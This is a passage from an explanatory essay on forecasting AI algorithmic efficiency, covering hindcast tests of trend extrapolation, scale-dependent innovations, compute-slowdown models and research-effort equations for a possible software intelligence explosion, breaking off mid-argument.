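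K = 0.3 is an assumption. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, which makes her expected squared error, relative to that estimate, (m−1)/(m−3) times larger. The error is 29% larger with ten yearly changes and twice as large with five.

The table also assumes that the trend's drift and amount of noise stay the same throughout. If no method could ever be more than a million times as efficient as today's, every number in the last row would be wrong, including the bottom of the band. The formula doesn't account for this possibility, because neither K nor m contains information about a ceiling that progress has not yet approached. The band therefore includes parameter uncertainty and future noise, but not structural uncertainty.

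### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only the data from before them. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. These included chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53.

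For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward one year at a time and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the K estimated from its own window because some technologies are much noisier than others (K is about 0.02 for milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing). This put all the errors on the same scale so that they could be pooled.

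The tests used only six years of data for a 20-year forecast, to get as many test cases as possible. With m = 5 and τ = 20, the formula gives a standard deviation of 10K for the forecast error. For solar panels, with a K of about 0.15, one standard deviation is a factor of 4.5 in either direction. A successful test therefore means that the forecasts missed by about as much as the formula predicted, not that they were precise.

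By that standard the formula did well on the shape and less well on the size. Errors grew with the horizon at the predicted pace, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to follow another. They changed the noise so that each year's shock carries over a fraction θ of the previous one:

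n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. Running the same forecasts on thousands of artificial data sets simulated from the model showed how much mismatch chance could produce. The results were compatible with θ = 0.63 and ruled out θ = 0.

They picked 0.63 because it fits the errors, so some agreement was inevitable, but a single number could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons. Measuring θ directly in each technology and averaging gives only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors, though these measurements are poor because most of the series are short. It's also possible that a θ of 0.63 makes up for something missing from the model, such as drifts that change over time. Either way, the band should be wider. In the worked case, a θ of 0.63 widens the five-year band to between 83x and 707x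 and increases the 20-year error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 23.

Several of the 53 technologies had clear trend breaks. The model contains no breaks, but the hindcasts covered periods that did, so the measured errors include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. The best evidence for this is that the errors kept falling as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if each technology has a stable drift. If drifts changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

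Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to fall slightly short of the forecast. This is some sign of slowing, but few technologies have records long enough to test it.

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar prices to forecast prices in 2030. In their central forecast, prices kept falling by about 10% a year. They also gave a probability of roughly 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, a possibility that a plain extrapolation would have left out.

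### Does it help to know why costs fall?

A time trend contains no causes. The main alternative, the experience curve, does at least suggest one. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the yearly version of this relationship is:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω × (x(t) − x(t−1)) + noise

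The constant ω measures how strongly costs respond to experience. For solar panels it is about −0.38, so costs fall 23% with each doubling of experience.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the experience curve the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, the experience curve only slightly outperformed the time trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had already found that the two methods performed almost equally well on very similar data.

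Experience curves and time trends give similar forecasts because cumulative production usually grows at a steady exponential rate. If x rises by the same amount r every year, the experience curve becomes a time trend with a drift of ωr. In the solar data, r is 0.318 and the experience curve implies a drift of −0.121, the same as fitting a time trend directly. Fluctuations in yearly production have little effect on this similarity because the running total smooths them out.

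The two forecasts would differ if production suddenly stopped growing. Under the time trend, costs would keep falling at the old rate, while under the experience curve, the fall would slow. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between cost and production is well established but the causal link is not, because cheaper products also sell more. In AI, computation and research spending likewise grew rapidly throughout the period in which researchers measured efficiency, so forecasters can't use the good record of time trends to determine what would happen if that growth stopped.

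Another way to try to improve on a straight line is to fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) compared S-curves with a simple model from the same statistical family as the random walk. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curve's percentage errors were about a hundred times larger. The paper recommends the simple model. S-curves do better at forecasting how widely people adopt a technology. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues fitted them to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and starting from 5% adoption. But all 120 technologies had completed their S-curves, so the sample can't show how to recognise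 a curve that is about to bend.

For a young technology such as AI, forecasters gain little from using trend data alone to estimate where the trend will level off. A straight line is the better default over the medium term.

### Do the tests carry over to AI?

No one has run hindcasts on this scale for algorithmic efficiency. INET Oxford, the institute behind much of this work, is planning a programme on technological change that will cover the energy transition and the performance and spread of AI. For now, applying the method to AI means relying on its results for chemicals and computer hardware, and there are several reasons to be cautious about doing so.

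The AI record is short, about a decade at best and only two or three years for many of the newer estimates. The hindcasts also used only six years of costs at a time, and the formula widens the band for a short record, so the shortness alone is less of a problem than it seems. But curves of many different shapes can fit a short record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models AI capabilities as the sum of advances in base models and in reasoning, and finds a plateau "highly plausible" on the data available at the time. It could only check how well its curves fit past data, because there were too few data points to hold some back. The acceleration in pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham examined points away from a plateau.

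Progress in older information technologies may also have been faster than exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* could not reject the hypothesis that their doubling times have been getting shorter. Farmer and Lafond mention similar findings about computers and suggest that a steady exponential may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less, though 50 years is still far longer than the medium term.

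As a partial remedy, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests following several trends at once, including computation, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Agreement between them should raise confidence. But these trends all depend on the same companies and the same investment, so one shock could disrupt them all at once. The review acknowledges that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

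A more damaging objection is that nobody observes efficiency directly. A solar panel's price is on an invoice, but a training method's efficiency has to be estimated with another statistical model. With m = 10 and K = 0.3, the random walk implies a 95% range for the yearly gain of about 2.5x to 3.6x. Ho and colleagues' original interval is much wider, at 1.8x to 6.3x. With that much uncertainty in the drift, the five-year band in the worked case would widen from 107x–553x to about 43x–1,400x. At 20 years, the error would be a factor of nearly 700 in either direction.

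If every estimate of efficiency is too high by the same factor, the drift is unaffected because it depends only on differences. Errors that change over time can distort it, and the random walk is especially sensitive to an error in the latest observation, which moves both the starting point and the slope. With ten yearly changes on record, overstating today's efficiency by a factor of two would inflate a five-year forecast by a factor of 2.8. Wrong guesses about the computation used for the newest models could easily cause an error that large, so for AI it is safer to fit the slope to many models than to rely on two endpoints.

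AI efficiency is also improving faster than any technology in the sample. DNA sequencing comes closest, at about 2.3x a year, then hard disks at 1.8x. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress tend to have noisier progress, though they know of no reason to have expected this. Extending their two fitted curves to 3x a year gives a K of 0.54 or 0.86, so the 0.3 in the worked case is best read as an optimistic assumption. Even a K of 0.54 would widen the five-year band to between 55x and about 1,070x, and raise the 20-year error to a factor of 66.

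Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the data come from experience curves that someone thought worth publishing. A product whose costs stopped falling early would be less likely to appear. Removing the 13 technologies without significant improvement makes the bias worse, because the test for improvement used each technology's full record, and a forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would pass.

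In reply, Farmer and Lafond can point out that their results barely changed when they removed half of the technologies at random. This shows that no small group drives the findings, but it can't reveal a bias that the whole sample shares. Their stronger reply is that flawed data make the method look less accurate than it is. A 1980 television was much better than a 1950 one, but prices alone don't capture that improvement. Cleaner data should make the errors smaller, though how far this offsets the survivor bias is unknown. The bias matters most for estimating the risk that a trend stops, which is what an AI forecaster would most like to measure.

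Papers that forecast AI capabilities contain similar warnings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, says that real forecasts will have larger errors than its own simple projection. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues project growth of 0.55 units a year on their scale of general ability, from about 2.75 in October 2025 to about 4.4 in October 2028. They note that the same method would have slightly underestimated progress if used in September 2024, but one small error is weak evidence for or against the method.

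Extrapolating AI efficiency over five years is still defensible despite these objections, but the error band should be wider than the standard formula gives. An error of a factor of four to six in either direction is more realistic than 2.3. Extrapolating over 20 years isn't useful, because the band covers several orders of magnitude even before considering a ceiling.

### A conditional projection to 2030

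Another way to project a trend that might break is to state the conditions it needs to continue, then project what happens if they hold. Bengio and colleagues do this in their 2026 safety report, where they write that the computation used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data, while efficiency keeps improving 2x to 6x a year.

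The report doesn't multiply the efficiency gains by the growth in physical computation, but doing so gives a projection of effective compute. With four years of efficiency gains at those rates and 125 times the physical computation, effective compute would grow between 2,000-fold and about 160,000-fold. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about efficiency, since the projection uses a single figure for physical computation.

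That figure is less certain than it looks. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues write that training computation will be roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes five. The two figures appear to use different starting dates or different assumptions, and swapping one for the other changes the projection by a factor of about 25.

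Some evidence supports this condition. The largest training runs of 2030 would need an estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and Bengio and colleagues judge that planned power supplies in the US could support runs of around 10 gigawatts. They also cite an estimate that chip production could allow 100,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, ten times more than the trend requires. High-quality text is running short, but images, video and AI-written text could supply more training data if developers learn to use them well. Funding is less certain. The next generation of training runs could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and companies may stop paying if the returns disappoint.

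Analysts can check the projection for computation by counting power stations, chip factories and investment plans and comparing them with what the trend would require. Efficiency has no equivalent check, because nobody can count algorithms that researchers have not yet discovered. Bengio and colleagues simply extend the historical range forward, and report that experts disagree about how long it can last, especially after 2030.

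They also give no probability that current trends will continue. A government planning for 2030 would need one, because a projection conditional on those trends can be sound even if they are unlikely to continue. Multiplying the two trends also assumes they are independent, so efficiency would keep improving at the same rate even if computation stopped growing. An experience curve would predict a slowdown in that case, as would any theory that researchers need ever larger experiments to find better methods.

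## How efficiency gains depend on growing computation

Efficiency gains could depend on growing computation because some methods only help in large training runs, or because researchers need ever larger experiments to find new methods. In either case, a shortage of chips, power or money would slow efficiency gains as well as the growth of computation.

### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which a team at MIT published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, tries to account for the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies over about a decade. The team built a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one modern component at a time for its predecessor, retrained the model, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

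Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44x as efficient, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) made it 1.17x as efficient. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range (1.87x) and from a better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters (1.67x). Papers that introduced an innovation generally reported larger gains than later papers that compared several.

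The gains also overlapped, so testing components one by one exaggerates what they contribute together. When the team reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in a Model T.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team used published estimates. For mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, they used a gain of about 2x. Even with generous allowances for everything else, the total gain was less than 100x, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

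### Gains that grow with the training run

The team then compared the Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach 4.4, where a lower loss is better.

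Scaling laws explain why the gap widens. The team fitted L = L0 + a·C^(−b) to each design, with L0 set at 1.9, and found that b was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For a Transformer with the four older components it was 0.089, so the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the slope. Setting the losses of two designs equal and solving for computation gives:

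gain = C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(b_new/b_old − 1)

With these values, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation therefore multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. If b were the same for both designs, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every size.

Scale-dependent innovations, like this one, are improvements whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of training computation. The study's other example is a change in how developers divide computation between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that parameters and data should grow about equally. By the MIT team's formula, switching to the newer rule yields almost no efficiency gain at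 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 3.4x at 10^22 and more than 9x at 2 × 10^23.

In the revised version of the study, extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x from all these innovations. The Transformer contributes 72% and the rebalancing of parameters and data another 16%. Because gains multiply, these percentages are shares of the logarithm of the total gain. They correspond to factors of roughly 350 and 4, and everything else contributes a factor of less than 3. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations give a total gain of only about 20x, so a decade of new methods helped people training small models far less than it helped leading laboratories.

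The estimate is still 6.5 times lower than 22,000x. Better data, better tokenization and many small improvements could explain the difference, or 22,000x could be too high. The first version of the study accounted for 6,930x, which shows how easily such estimates change.

The estimated total efficiency gain is sensitive to assumptions because it relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude less than the runs of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, gives a total gain between 485x and about 36,000x. Letting the fitted curve shift at 10^16 FLOP as well widens the range to between 17x and 2.2 million x. The two scale-dependent innovations account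 for most of the gain in all these cases.

The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have published little on how to scale it up. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design changes the exponent. One study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers, while another that compared several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, found little difference. The direction of the MIT result is more credible than its size, because the gap widens within the experiments themselves.

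Innovations that depend on large amounts of computation are, almost by definition, hard to test with little of it. Researchers writing for Epoch AI sorted algorithms into those that depend on computation and those that don't, partly by checking which ones appeared only in the largest models. They had too little computation to test a full mixture-of-experts design, which is one of the algorithms more likely to depend on scale.

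### Progress without discoveries

Because some efficiency gains grow with computation, the measured rate of improvement depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers keep training the same modern Transformer, with mixture of experts, while frontier computation grows 4.2-fold a year. The measured gain over an LSTM would rise by roughly 60–75% a year, even though nobody had invented anything. Measured against a Transformer without mixture of experts, the gain would stay at 2x, so the rate of progress would be zero. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that rapid progress relative to an old method doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current ones.

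The smooth exponential trend in past data could therefore come from one big discovery in 2017 combined with a steady increase in computation, rather than from a steady flow of discoveries. A steady flow would be a good reason to expect more discoveries. If the trend came from one discovery and growing computation, it would flatten if computation stopped growing, and it could also flatten eventually if no comparable discovery followed.

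In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, treats all this as only weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past. That seems right if computation keeps growing, since the mechanism behind the old trend would still operate. Forethought sees stronger evidence that restricting algorithmic progress without restricting computation would probably not work. Developers could still get more out of methods they already know by training larger models.

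### Measuring at the old scale and the new one

The distortion that scale dependence causes in a forecast depends on how much computation grew between the two models being compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods. It calculates from its scaling law for the 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3x.

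The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using only 10^25 FLOP, as in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The methods are the same in both calculations, but some of them work better in the larger run.

A forecast should use the 3x figure if it assumes training runs keep growing at the recent pace, because future methods will also benefit from larger runs. If computation stays fixed, the figure is 2.5x. Over five years, progress comes to about 410x at the unrounded ratio of 3.3x a year, compared with 98x at 2.5x.

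Davidson asks whether AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. He concludes that scale dependence makes this only slightly less likely, because he guesses that companies compare models only months or a year apart. The bias from scale dependence can be much larger over longer periods. In another of his hypothetical examples, mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. Someone who measured its benefit only at the larger scale would greatly overestimate its benefit at the smaller one.

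Published estimates are more prone to this bias than a company's internal ones. Training computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period Ho and colleagues studied. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at the old scale, which outsiders cannot make themselves.

Even the 2.5x figure assumes that researchers would keep finding new methods at the same pace after computation stopped growing. They might not, since their experiments also use computation.

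### A model of a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if experiments were the bottleneck. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

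Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training computation C:

Y = F(A·C)

The other describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−p) · E^q

E is the computation spent on experiments. The exponent q sets how much additional experiments help, and p sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^q/A^p. That rate can stay constant only if E^q and A^p grow equally fast. After an adjustment period, efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as experimental computation, where r = q/p is the returns to research. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months when computation grows as fast as it does now.

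If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research computation, both grow at its rate, g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then:

g_Y = γ · (1 + r) · g

These are growth rates of logarithms, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whose doubling time then goes from seven months to fourteen.

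If r is 1 and computation grows fourfold a year, efficiency also grows fourfold and effective compute grows sixteenfold. If computation growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency growth slows to twofold too, and effective compute grows only fourfold. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency would keep growing fourfold regardless of computation would have expected effective compute to grow eightfold.

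To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with computation in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, though less after correcting for how each model's computation was divided between parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. It supports the link between effective compute and capability but does not test whether experiments drive efficiency.

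The same data also give an efficiency gain of 3.5x a year, though with a 95% interval of about 1.9x to 37x.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, computation grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. If they must succeed 80% of the time instead of half, they would reach the one-month milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the dates depend on one company's projections from 2025.

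When they let γ fall as computation grows, as the flattening in their plots suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### If efficiency does not depend on computation

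The proportional result fails if efficiency would improve just as quickly without more computation. Slower growth in computation would then affect only the physical part of effective compute. With computation growing fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, halving the growth rate of computation would slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter. If computation stopped growing, the time horizon would keep growing at nearly half its previous rate, whereas in the model of Whitfill and colleagues it would eventually stop.

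Past data can't easily distinguish between these possibilities because computation and efficiency rose together. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. This shows that the company considers experiments worth paying for, but a laboratory with half the computation might choose its experiments more carefully and lose much less than half of its progress. The model also assumes that AI systems doing research cannot make up for scarce computation.

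However, the MIT findings make complete independence unlikely. Even if researchers could discover new methods without large experiments, scale-dependent methods would still yield smaller gains if training runs stopped growing. The model of Whitfill and colleagues does not include this effect, but it works in the same direction.

### How fast computation is growing

Growth in computation has already slowed from its peak. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI estimated in November that total installed capacity grew 2.6x in the year to 2026. It had earlier estimated average growth of about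 3.3x a year since 2022.

Leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. It estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown faster still, at about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x).

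Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If the largest run grew 5x a year and the world's computing capacity grew 2.6x, the run's share of that capacity would nearly double every year. Developers can sustain this for a while by training for longer or taking chips from other uses. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, so the chips used for research are increasingly valuable for serving that demand instead.

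Chip supply also depends on few companies. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A delay at one designer can therefore affect the whole industry. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York state's consumption. A June 2026 analysis in the same overview projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would need savings or outside money to keep building at the same pace.

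Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. In its 2026 report, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but argues that scaling is running into shortages of data and computation (summarised in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to drive the next phase, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Constantin also reports growing local opposition to data centres in the US, where voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

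It is hard to say that capacity has reached a limit when it is growing 2.6x a year. The panel has a stronger case on cost and data, and its view fits the figures better as a prediction that growth will slow further. But its hope that smarter algorithms will take over from scaling is hard to reconcile with the MIT finding that most past efficiency gains needed growing computation. Reasoning methods may be an exception, since the MIT experiments did not cover them.

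As a rough illustration, suppose that efficiency improves 3x a year while training computation grows 5x a year, and that growth in computation then slows to 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of new chip capacity. The table shows what happens to efficiency under three assumptions. The middle row uses the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, who account for about two thirds of the research input. Their number grows 1.6x a year.

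| What drives efficiency | Gain per year after the slowdown | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training scale nor experimental computation | 3x | 243x |
| Researchers and experimental computation | 2.2x | about 55x |
| Computation alone | 1.9x | about 23x |

The figure in the middle row leaves out scale-dependent innovations, and including them would lower it. A forecaster who expects growth in computation to slow this much, and research to remain mainly human work, should therefore plan on efficiency gains of around 2x a year rather than 3x.

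## How research effort and automation set the pace

Better methods come from research, so how fast they improve depends on how much research developers do as well as how much computation they have. A standard equation in economics relates research effort to the pace of progress. It implies that efficiency can improve at a steady rate only while research effort keeps growing. It also gives the condition under which AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate rather than fade.

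### The research equation

Tadepalli uses the common form of the equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, which we can treat for now as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then have to look elsewhere for the next improvement.

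Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ · R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ·g_R and A^β at β·g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

g_A = λ·g_R / β

Steady efficiency growth therefore requires steadily growing research effort, and halving the growth rate of effort eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model has the same structure, with computation for experiments in place of R.

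Efficiency growth adjusts gradually when growth in research effort changes, which matters for forecasts. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that research effort and efficiency both grow 2.4x a year, or 0.86 log points (the yearly change in the natural logarithm). If hiring then slows so that effort grows by only 1.5x a year, or 0.43 log points, efficiency growth falls to 1.9x a year after one year, 1.7x after two and 1.6x after five. A forecaster who checked the trend a year after the slowdown would see only about half of its eventual effect.

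If effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. With the same numbers, it would rise about 5x over five years, compared with 74x if effort kept growing at the old rate.

### When AI does the research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, r equals λ/β. As long as people do the research, r determines how much efficiency improves as the workforce grows, and r = 1 is not a threshold.

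That changes if AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. A method that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives:

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If r is greater than 1, λ is greater than β and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if λ were 1 and the first doubling took a year.

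| Returns to research, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 174 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 1.5 months |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite in less than five years. That can't happen, so the equation must fail by the time methods approach the ceiling, or earlier. Before then, progress could be extremely fast. Self-sustaining acceleration like this, with hardware and human researchers held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. When r is only slightly above 1, progress would hardly be explosive at first, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency would only cut the doubling time from 12 months to 8.

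### The case for an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that r is probably above 1. It starts from AI systems that can do everything a remote worker at a leading AI company can do. Soon after building them, a company could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then be much faster than today whatever the value of r, but r would determine whether progress kept accelerating.

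To estimate how fast software improves, Eth and Davidson use two measurements of language models. Training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, which they consider too slow because it leaves out gains from later training. The cost of running a model of a given quality halves about every 4 months, which they consider too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of 6 months, or 4x a year. They also argue that this rate understates progress, since AI has become more useful mainly by learning to do new things rather than by doing old things more cheaply.

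Research effort, approximated by the number of researchers, has probably grown more slowly than software has improved. In the research equation, that means an r above 1. Tadepalli lists the estimated range for r as 1 to 4.

Some kinds of algorithm have improved much faster than others. In a study of many classes of algorithm that Forethought cites, about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average when applied to very large data sets, but nearly half hardly improved over several decades. Estimates of r also vary between fields. Tadepalli collects estimates with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the estimate for language models, which matters most here, has a range entirely above 1.

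### Two conditions instead of one

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI systems can do, with humans doing the rest. Efficiency is how much research the systems do per unit of computation on the tasks they can do.

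Improvements in AI capability and efficiency each have a limited effect on research output without the other. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. For example, if AI systems supply twice as much labour as the human staff, total research output can be at most three times what the humans would produce alone, even if AI can do every task.

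The opposite problem arises when AI labour is plentiful but some tasks still need people. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process increasingly determines the pace of the whole. In the model, output can then be at most this many times what the human staff could produce alone:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

How much AI labour can raise research output depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With the baseline σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about 6-fold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

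An explosion therefore requires both limits to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each condition has its own returns:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R > 1

capability returns = g_α / ((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1

Efficiency grows at rate g_ν, and the human-only share of tasks shrinks at rate g_α. Both conditions use the growth of research effort, g_R, so we can estimate them from past trends without waiting for AI to automate research fully.

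### Putting numbers on the conditions

Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5x, using a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2x a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models, because an explosion depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers, and the MIT team's estimate for innovations that work equally well at every scale, which is only 0.09 log points a year, or about 1.1x.

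Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown 0.86 log points a year since late 2022. Dividing annual efficiency growth of 0.92 log points by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace.

Small changes in the method can move this result to either side of 1:

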